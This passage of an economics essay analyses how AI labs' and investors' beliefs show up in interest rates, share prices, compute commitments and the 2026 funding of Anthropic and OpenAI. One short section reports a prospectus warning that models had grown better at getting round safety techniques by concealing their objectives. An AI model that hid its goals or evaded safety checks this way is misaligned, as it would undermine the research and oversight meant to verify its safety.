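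Some evidence points the other way. For 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers considered in 2016, the expected dates were later in more recent surveys. Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself.

A field can also attract optimists without being too optimistic. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2035, the average person expects it in 2070, and people who enter the field expect it in 2050. The field's members are more optimistic than average but still 15 years too pessimistic.

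Beliefs about safety also affect who enters the field, since people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build may never seek funding. Suppose equal numbers of potential founders put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%, an average of about 20%. If those who say 50% refuse to build AI, the average among the rest is 5.5%, even before investors choose whom to fund. Selection can also produce a worried group. The audience at a Harvard event on extinction risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event began, although the question differed slightly from the one researchers had answered.

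Amodei and Musk show that fear of AI doesn't always keep founders out of the field. Some may enter because they trust their own lab to be safer than its rivals, the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium". If so, entry selects for optimism about one's own lab, whatever the founder thinks of AI in general. Surveys of views on AI in general would miss this optimism.

### What prices can reveal

Sarma and colleagues treat heavy investment in AI as evidence about AI's future, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But inferring investors' beliefs from prices requires knowing why they buy.

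Interest rates might reveal beliefs about AI, since fear of extinction discourages saving and so should push them up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that expecting explosive growth has the same effect, because someone who expects to be much richer also has little reason to save. In the simplest model, the long-term rate after inflation is

r = ρ + γg + h

where ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth were certain to jump to 11% halfway through a 30-year loan, the rate on that loan would be 7.5%.

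If investors put the chance of the same boom at 20%, the rate rises much less, to about 3.5%. Even an unlimited boom with that probability could not push it above 3.74%, because the most a boom can do is make the repayment worthless to the lender. A 20% chance of extinction within the 30 years would also produce a rate of 3.74%, since repayment would be worthless then too. Ordinary economic news can move rates by this much. Low rates therefore suggest that most investors don't confidently expect AI to transform the economy, but investors may still see a substantial minority chance that it will.

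In a 2025 study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields on American bonds typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model with one average household, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. Alternatively, people may have feared for their own wages and wanted to save more, which such a model leaves out.

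The same fear could raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model of this, which AI agents worked out from Chen's outline. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. If it happens, total consumption rises by half, but households' share of it halves, so they consume a quarter less than before. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%.

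With a risk aversion of γ = 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household after its consumption has fallen by a quarter. AI shares therefore pay most when households most need the money, so households will pay extra for them as insurance.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | Price of AI shares (multiple of dividends) | Price of other shares (multiple of dividends) |
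|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends, even though nobody in the model overestimates AI. Nearly all of the difference comes from fear of the singularity. By Chen's formulas, AI shares would be only about 4% more expensive if households' consumption rose by half along with everyone else's. Extinction risk narrows the gap because AI shares are worthless as insurance if nobody survives to collect.

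A high valuation therefore does not necessarily mean that investors are too optimistic. The buyers in Chen's model take the possibility of dramatic progress seriously but dread it. Chen also shows that such households might prefer to stop AI development altogether, though this result holds only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction.

The model shows that insurance could explain high prices, but it does not measure how many investors buy AI shares for this reason. It also assumes that all households have the same beliefs, so it can't separate the demand for insurance from the enthusiasm of the most eager buyers, and either would raise the price.

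Insurance explains the price of public AI shares better than it explains the money that private labs raise. In Chen's model, households buy public shares because they cannot buy stakes in private AI companies, whose owners gain from a singularity. A venture fund or a billionaire with a large stake in a lab has no wages to protect, so optimism is a more likely reason for them to pay a very high price. A pension fund might buy a stake as insurance, because AI may threaten its members' jobs.

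## How much computing power to buy

A developer's compute commitments are a clearer sign of its beliefs than share purchases are of an investor's. People may buy AI shares out of optimism, as insurance or in the hope of reselling them, whereas a lab promises its own money years ahead based on a forecast. It may owe more than it earns if it buys too much computing power, and must turn customers away or rent extra capacity at a high price if it buys too little.

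### Ordering before demand is known

A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a new data centre usually takes one to two years to build. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years, and a new chip factory four to five. On this estimate, each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the wait. Builders can move faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

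Waiting matters because errors in a growth forecast compound. Suppose a lab has $10 billion in annual revenue and doesn't know whether that will grow fivefold or tenfold each year. The two forecasts are $50 billion and $100 billion after one year, and $250 billion and $1 trillion after two.

Epoch AI expects investors to deal with this uncertainty by scaling up gradually, checking the returns on each step before paying for the next. But when revenue multiplies every year and construction takes two years, a lab that waits for the results of one step will be late with the next.

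### Amodei's trillion-dollar example

According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that buying too little computing power could send Anthropic's customers to competitors, while committing to too much could leave the company unable to pay. Anthropic therefore planned around a demand scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected actual demand to exceed about nine times in ten.

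On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave a numerical example of the risk of buying too much computing power. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would cover only a quarter of the annual bill.

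Amodei is very optimistic about AI progress but less sure when revenue will follow. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, quotes his forecast that AI could amount to "a country of geniuses" in a data centre within one to two years. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of spending without understanding the risks, though he said Anthropic was buying about as much computing power as the biggest labs.

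Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that Anthropic's purchases would also make sense for someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei replied that he found it hard to imagine the industry earning less than trillions by 2030, but that a company that bought its computing power a year too early would destroy itself. His two claims are consistent, because a bettor who follows the Kelly rule never stakes everything on a bet that might fail.

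The $800 billion example exaggerates the danger of a small error because the lab spends all its forecast revenue on computing. In another example from the same interview, a lab spends $100 billion on computing, half of it to train new models, and earns $150 billion in revenue. If revenue fell 20% short, that lab would still make $20 billion, and it would lose money only if the shortfall exceeded a third. A year's delay in tenfold growth would still ruin it, because it would earn $15 billion and owe $100 billion for computing.

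### A lab with $100 billion

A simple model shows how a lab's beliefs about demand affect how much computing power it buys. The lab has $100 billion and must order computing power before it knows next year's demand. Each dollar of computing power brings in $1.50 if customers want it and nothing if they don't. Demand will be $300 billion with a true probability of 0.75, and $100 billion otherwise. The lab can buy on credit and pays its suppliers at the end of the year.

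If it buys C billion dollars of computing, with C between 67 and 200, it ends with 100 + C/2 when demand is high and 200 − C when demand is low. A lab that believes the probability of high demand is q, and maximises its expected log growth rate, chooses

C = 200(2q − 1)

as long as q is at least two-thirds. A more pessimistic lab buys $67 billion, because it can sell that much even when demand is low.

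| Believed chance of high demand | Computing bought | Final wealth if demand is high | Final wealth if demand is low | Average | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds or less | $67 billion | $133 billion | $133 billion | $133 billion | 0.288 |
| 0.75 (accurate) | $100 billion | $150 billion | $100 billion | $137.5 billion | 0.304 |
| 0.9 | $160 billion | $180 billion | $40 billion | $145 billion | 0.212 |
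| 1 | $200 billion | $200 billion | 0 | $150 billion | minus infinity |

The lab that believes the probability is 0.9 grows more slowly on average than the accurate lab, by 0.092, which equals the relative entropy of its belief. Yet in any single year it has a 75% chance of finishing ahead. If both labs faced the same choice every year, with demand rising in line with their capital, the overoptimistic lab would have a 42% chance of being ahead after three years and a 24% chance after five.

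The lab that is certain of high demand does best until the first bad year, when it loses everything. After three good years, it would have $800 billion and the accurate lab about $340 billion. A diversified backer who doesn't mind risk would prefer the certain lab's plan even knowing the true odds, because the average result is $150 billion instead of $137.5 billion.

In this model, excessive caution slows growth much less than excessive optimism does. The pessimistic lab's log growth rate is 0.016 below the accurate lab's, about a sixth of the overoptimistic lab's shortfall. But the pessimistic lab finishes last whenever demand is high, so anyone who compared the labs after a high-demand year would rank them from most to least optimistic.

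Differences in risk aversion can hide these differences in belief. A lab that puts the chance of high demand at 0.9 would buy $100 billion of computing power, the same as the accurate lab, if its risk aversion γ were about 3.7 instead of 1. A lab with accurate beliefs and a γ of about 0.27 would buy $160 billion. Amodei's caution could therefore reflect a modest forecast of revenue, or a high forecast combined with a strong dislike of bankruptcy.

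Ordering cautiously becomes more attractive if a lab can rent extra computing power once it knows demand. Suppose short-term computing costs 25% more than computing ordered in advance, so that each dollar spent on it brings in $1.20. In a good year, a lab that ordered $67 billion in advance could spend $167 billion from its sales on short-term computing to serve the other $200 billion of demand. It would end a good year with $167 billion and a bad one with $133 billion. With this option, even the accurate lab should order only $67 billion in advance. The option is worth little, though, if every lab needs extra capacity at once and none is available.

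### How the cautious forecast turned out

Demand in 2026 exceeded what Anthropic had prepared for. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The forecast Amodei refused to bet on, tenfold annual growth from $10 billion at the start of the year, would have brought the annual rate to only about $42 billion by mid-August.

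To keep up, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing on short contracts during the quarter, at prices it describes as significantly higher than in its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. At the earlier ratio, the quarter's computing bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. This is a rough estimate of what the shortage cost, because the ratio also depends on how much computing Anthropic used for research. The estimate also leaves out any customers Anthropic couldn't serve.

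Amodei said in February that labs make profits when they underestimate demand and losses when they overestimate it. Anthropic underestimated demand in the third quarter but reported an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The shortage of computing power therefore reduced its profit but did not eliminate it.

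A company that plans around the 10th percentile of its forecast should expect to run short of capacity in most years, so the shortage doesn't prove that Anthropic's forecast was too pessimistic. Anthropic may have judged the odds correctly and decided that paying extra for short-term computing power was better than risking bankruptcy.

Anthropic's growth has also slowed since the spring. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, which compounds to about 4.6-fold a year. That is slightly below the fivefold rate that Amodei said would bankrupt a lab that had planned for tenfold growth. At that pace, Anthropic's revenue would reach an annual rate of about $560 billion by the end of 2027, and a lab with that revenue would be in serious trouble if it had ordered $1 trillion of computing a year. So far, Anthropic seems to have bought too little computing for 2026 but to have been right to refuse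 the trillion-dollar order.

The slowdown may have little to do with computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames it mainly on rivals' better models and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models. If Mowshowitz is right, the slower growth is weak evidence that caution drove customers away.

### Nine totals for one company

By November, Anthropic's obligations came to $900.9 billion, which looks like a reversal of Amodei's caution. Press reports in the preceding weeks had given very different totals. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO spotlight falls on its potential US$750 billion AI compute tab* (Li, 2026) appeared before the prospectus was published on 26 October. Several more totals followed, including those in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami,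 2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518 billion | Early headline total | PYMNTS |
| 21 October | Up to $750 billion | Potential commitments in the draft | Li |
| 26 October | $417 billion | Future computing and infrastructure leases | Hoffman and colleagues |
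| 26 October | $542–567 billion | The same $417 billion, plus capacity starting in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| 26 October | At least $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases alone, or with chip leases | Kahn |
| 26 October | $637 billion | Computing commitments as counted by the investor Tomasz Tunguz | Fried |
| 28 October | About $800 billion | Compute commitments in the prospectus | Mowshowitz |
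| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September | Rijo |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, updated | EconoTimes |

Much of the variation comes from what people counted, since readers of the same prospectus arrived at totals from $417 billion to about $800 billion. The narrower totals leave out either purchases or leases, or contracts that start later. Only the two November totals are clearly comparable, and they differ by $5.5 billion. Anthropic signed new contracts during these weeks, and its commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the prospectus and the first amendment. But the gap of nearly $400 billion between the first and last totals overstates what Anthropic added between September and November.

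The $900.9 billion commitment is also much smaller than the one Amodei rejected, which was $1 trillion a year for five years. Anthropic's obligations run until 2045, and about half of the total falls after 2030. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion by September 2027, then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To pay that while spending 58% of its revenue on computing, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing as fast as it did that quarter, it would reach that level in about nine months. But Anthropic expects growth to slow, and it will need more computing than it has already ordered.

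Some of the commitments may never fall due. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions or can be terminated, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and nearly all of that $213.8 billion is payable after September 2027. Many of the conditions concern suppliers, which may fail to obtain financing, buildings or permits. Lenders are most likely to refuse suppliers after losing confidence in AI, and Anthropic might also need less capacity then. But a supplier could also fail to obtain what it needs while demand was strong, leaving Anthropic short of capacity again.

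### Paying for room to change course

Anthropic has tried to make its bet easier to scale back. In Anthropic Direct, its programme of dedicated data centres, it first secures the buildings and power, which take longest to build, and puts off ordering chips until it has more revenue figures and a better idea of its needs.

Anthropic also has an agreement to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. Fried reports that payments may reach $3.1 billion a month. The contract works like the short-term computing in the model, except that SpaceX can also withdraw the capacity when Anthropic needs it most.

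Customers can share the risk too. Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel. These contracts still cover little of the computing bill. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing them would cause a larger shortfall than the one in Amodei's bankruptcy example.

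Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. That would cover the obligations due by September 2027 almost twice over, even without revenue, but would pay the later bills for only about 13 months.

### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI appears to have bet more heavily than Anthropic relative to its sales. Its computing spending was running at about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. The $856 billion in spending it projected to investors in July 2026 is about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations are about 13 times its revenue on the same basis. The comparison is rough because projected spending is not the same measure as obligations.

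The two labs' forecasts missed in opposite directions. Anthropic ran short of computing, while OpenAI's results have been nearly 20% below its internal projections. Amodei's example has the same proportional shortfall, but OpenAI hasn't gone bankrupt. Most of its projected bill is not yet due, and it always planned to spend more than it earned and raise the difference from investors.

Rapid growth also makes a shortfall less serious. At OpenAI's third-quarter growth rate of nearly 50%, a company 20% below its target would reach it only about seven weeks late. Overestimating the growth rate would be more worrying, because the shortfall would keep widening. A company that expected 60% growth a quarter and achieved 50% would be 6% short after one quarter, 23% short after a year and 40% short after two years. We can't tell from a single figure which kind of error OpenAI made.

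Anthropic, whose chief executive argued for caution, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI. The labs also differ in their models and customers, so the gap doesn't show that caution raised revenue.

### Before the bills arrive

The experience of 2026 shows that a lab can be too cautious even when its leaders expect extremely fast progress. Anthropic's caution raised its computing costs and may have lost it customers. But labs and their backers could easily draw too strong a conclusion from this. In the model, if an observer initially thought the beliefs of 0.75 and 0.9 equally likely to be right, one year of high demand would raise the probability of the more optimistic belief from 50% to only about 55%.

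A year of low demand would be much more informative, cutting that probability to about 29%. Neither lab's largest commitments have yet been tested by such a year. Anthropic's bills rise most steeply after September 2027, and until then its revenue and cash reserves can't show whether it has ordered too much computing power.

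## Who received the money, and on what terms

Frontier labs raise money from investors, suppliers and lenders, who have different aims. A venture fund hopes for one enormous success, a supplier wants to sell chips, and a lender wants repayment with interest. Someone who buys a listed share can sell it the next day.

### Money before a product

Some investors have funded companies on the strength of little more than a founder's forecast. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe AI far more capable than people. In September Reuters reported that the company had ten employees and had raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, still without a product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology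 chief, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab that summer, months before it released anything.

These investors had no revenue to check, so they were betting on fast progress and on the founders' ability. They were not necessarily overoptimistic. If success would make Safe Superintelligence worth $2 trillion, a $32 billion valuation is fair for a risk-neutral investor who puts the chance of success at 1.6%.

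Government investment funds have joined the later, larger rounds. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX also took part. Wired reported in July 2025 that Amodei had told staff that Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. Despite its caution about safety, the company still had to match its rivals' spending.

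### Suppliers as shareholders

When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, seven of its suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26.0 billion of shares at the offering price (Anthropic, 2026). AMD planned to buy about $2.5 billion, under a July pledge to invest up to $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). The $26.0 billion equals more than a third of what Anthropic must pay on its purchases and leases by September 2027, and much of it may therefore soon return to the suppliers.

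A supplier can afford to pay more for a lab's shares than an ordinary investor would. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a lab, which spends it all on extra chips from that chipmaker that cost $500 million to make. The chipmaker earns $500 million on the sale, so its shares need to be worth only $500 million for it to break even.

Suppliers' influence has limits, though. The shares Anthropic reserves mainly for business partners carry no votes, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon invested earlier, through notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) valued these shares at $152.8 billion at the offering price.

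Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026 from investors including Nvidia and funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. A month later SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over. SpaceX has since rented capacity in xAI's data centres to Anthropic, initially for a reported $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A lab that builds too much capacity can therefore survive by renting the excess to a rival that ordered too little. This would not help in a general slump, when nobody would need the spare capacity.

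### Labs that fund themselves

For years, Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Facebook's owner, Meta, could develop AI without outside funding. In 2024, Alphabet's operations generated $125 billion in cash, and it spent $53 billion on data centres and other capital investments. Meta's operations generated $91 billion, and it spent $39 billion. The founders of both companies control most of the votes, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote them.

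A company that funds itself can keep acting on its founder's beliefs, whether they are right or wrong. Meta's virtual-reality division lost about $64 billion between 2020 and 2024, more than most outside investors would have tolerated. Meta also kept spending after its shares fell by 11% in a day in October 2025. The fall came after Meta raised its forecast of AI spending, though a large tax charge in the same results may have contributed.

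AI has become expensive enough to reduce this independence. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds that same month, and Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Even so, people who lend to Alphabet or Meta can be sceptical about AI and still expect repayment, because they mainly need to believe that the company's advertising business will last.

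### How a supplier's guarantee works

Suppliers can also help a lab borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centres and chips, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

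The largest loan pays for Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company that exists only for this deal can borrow up to $34.5 billion to buy the chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the value of the chips they could seize.

If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers any shortfall for most of the lenders, up to a reported $29 billion.

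| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaulted while it owed the full $34.5 billion, and the chips sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get that $20 billion. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing.

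The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders for bearing this risk. If the A2 lenders were certain of repayment and neither group charged extra for uncertainty, the gap would imply that the B lenders saw a 12% chance of losing everything within five years. Lenders normally charge for uncertainty, so their estimate was probably lower. Epoch AI points out that the gap also overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 lenders are repaid before the B lenders.

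Broadcom has a reason to take risks that a lender would refuse. Suppose a supplier earns $10 billion on chips it could not otherwise sell, and would lose $20 billion if the lab defaulted. On average, the supplier profits from giving the guarantee as long as the chance of default is below 50%. But if it could sell the chips to someone else, which is likely during a shortage, it would gain much less from the guarantee.

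The guarantee may also be weaker than it looks, because Anthropic is most likely to default during a slump in AI, when used chips would be worth little and Broadcom's own sales would probably be falling.

Google supports the data centres in a similar way. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings that Fluidstack rents to supply computing capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders to one project, Lake Mariner, still charge 7.75% interest, which suggests they see considerable risk. Google is therefore Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and guarantor, and also competes with it for customers.

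Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. But it studied a lab whose revenue then grew fivefold in about five months, and OpenAI had more trouble raising money that autumn. The B lenders accepted Anthropic's risk directly, so some lenders shared its optimism, but they supplied only 13% of the chip loan.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

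Anthropic's prospectus, which appeared on 26 October, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 94 of its roughly 300 pages dealt with risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Financial journalists had already wondered how a company would word such a warning, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included an attempt.

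Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, and the company warned that a model with unintended goals could undermine that research. It also warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this might make it harder to measure how safe they are.

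Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger "quite a lot". He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated making AI do what people intend as an ordinary engineering problem. He also noted that Anthropic's business plan centred on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. Anthropic was therefore asking investors to back a very optimistic view of progress, whatever it thought about safety.

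The warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. American investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so a warning protects the company even if its executives think the danger is remote. Amodei's public estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly is better evidence, because the law did not require it.

### A record share sale

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had increased the offering to 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion. The suppliers' purchases raised the total to $119.5 billion, of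 which about $117.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, called the offering the largest initial public offering on record, with proceeds of $81 billion, which excludes the shares bought by the banks and suppliers.

The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. This was less than the $2 trillion people had expected earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), but 55% more than the $965 billion valuation in Anthropic's May funding round. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a shareholder who had suggested aiming for closer to $1 trillion. By 1 December the shares were trading above $110, which implies a value of about $2 trillion.

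Investors bought only about 8% of the company, so these prices may reflect the views of an unusually keen minority. But sceptics can now bet against the shares because the company is listed.

### OpenAI's unfinished round

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, it had cut the target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion.

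Reports differ on how much OpenAI has raised in this funding round. Deutscher reported that investors sent $11 billion on 6 November. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated CNBC's figure of $15 billion. But *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December. By then OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients was interested, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

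OpenAI had many backers, though. In March it had raised $122 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, at a valuation of about $850 billion. Even the reduced price in November was nearly 50% higher than that. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times' view that it is too soon to say OpenAI has missed its chance to lead the industry.

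### Why investors preferred Anthropic

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI asked too much for what it was selling.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First sought | About $87 billion, including $26 billion from suppliers | $30 billion |
| Raised by early December 2026 | $119.5 billion | $11–15 billion |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
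| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Valuation divided by annualised third-quarter revenue | 22 | 31 |

If investors had valued OpenAI's revenue as highly as Anthropic's, OpenAI would have been worth about $880 billion. Both companies' revenue grew by about 50% in the quarter, so faster recent growth doesn't justify valuing Anthropic's revenue more highly. OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through November.

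OpenAI also gave investors a reason to distrust its figures. In September it told them that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI lowered the revenue figure by more than a quarter but cut its valuation by only about a tenth. The episode is probably the best evidence that investors punish optimism about revenue once they learn the facts. But the first figure may have reflected a generous way of counting revenue rather than what OpenAI's managers expected.

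OpenAI also lost more relative to its revenue than Anthropic did. It spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while Anthropic spent about $1.03. EconoTimes warns that accounting differences limit the comparison, because OpenAI more often buys chips and servers while Anthropic rents capacity. Landymore reports that investors worried about how quickly OpenAI was using up cash and how little they could see of its finances.

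Product quality probably affected funding mainly through sales. Anthropic received 55% of business spending on direct access to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share, while OpenAI led among consumers. Anthropic said its typical customer was spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI's better models in the third quarter, but investors still preferred Anthropic's shares in November.

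Timing explains less than it seems to, because Anthropic sold its shares after AI shares fell in October, a fall that would have made it harder for any lab to raise money. The two explanations also overlap, because the 8 October news about OpenAI's revenue set off a drop in AI shares, according to Deutscher.

Weak shareholder rights do not explain the difference either. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can appoint most of its directors. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but said the score could fall to 5.5, depending on what the company disclosed about founder control and the trust. Public investors bought the shares knowing that they could not overrule the founders or the trust. Governance might have lowered the price, but estimating the effect would require a similar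 lab that gives shareholders control.

The labs' beliefs are the hardest explanation for their funding to test, because both labs expect rapid progress. The lab that spoke more openly about catastrophe raised more money, but it also had higher revenue and smaller losses, which could easily have outweighed any dislike investors had of its warnings. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both labs, which suggests that some of the largest backers are not choosing between labs based on their beliefs.

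### Does capital punish delay?

On 30 November, ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and the company wanted to improve its security and make its models better aligned with human intentions. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. The delay did not affect products already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

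*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The shares were already rising fast, from about $82 on 24 November to more than $110 on 1 December, an average of 7–8% on each of the four trading days. A 7% rise was therefore normal for that week and may not have been a reward for caution.

Much of that rise may have come from Anthropic's inclusion in stock market indices. Funds that track an index must buy shares in every company in it, whatever their managers think of them. Nolan also reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The rumours alarmed many people, but an investor might have taken them as a sign that Anthropic's models were extremely capable.

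The direct cost of the delay would be too small to see among these price movements. If the delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors discounted those profits at 10% a year, the company would lose about 1.1% of its value, or roughly $16 billion at the offering price. The loss would be larger if rivals used the six weeks to win customers permanently, but the price movements can't show that either.

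Anthropic was also unusually well placed to ignore its shareholders, because it had just received $117.6 billion and its founders controlled most of the votes. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus a month earlier that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay counts against that conclusion, although six weeks is short. Investors in the offering did not know about the delay, so the price doesn't show how much they would have paid for a lab that was about to slow down.

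The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. This decision was potentially more costly than a delay in training, because holding back a finished model reduces sales immediately rather than months later.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so its funding round is the only place to look for a market response. The round's target fell in the following weeks, but OpenAI's corrected revenue figure and the fall in AI shares came at almost the same time. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and the round was still incomplete two weeks later. If the missing model had been the main obstacle, its replacement should have helped. The complaints Landymore and Faisal relay are about OpenAI's valuation, spending and accounts.

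### Counting to two

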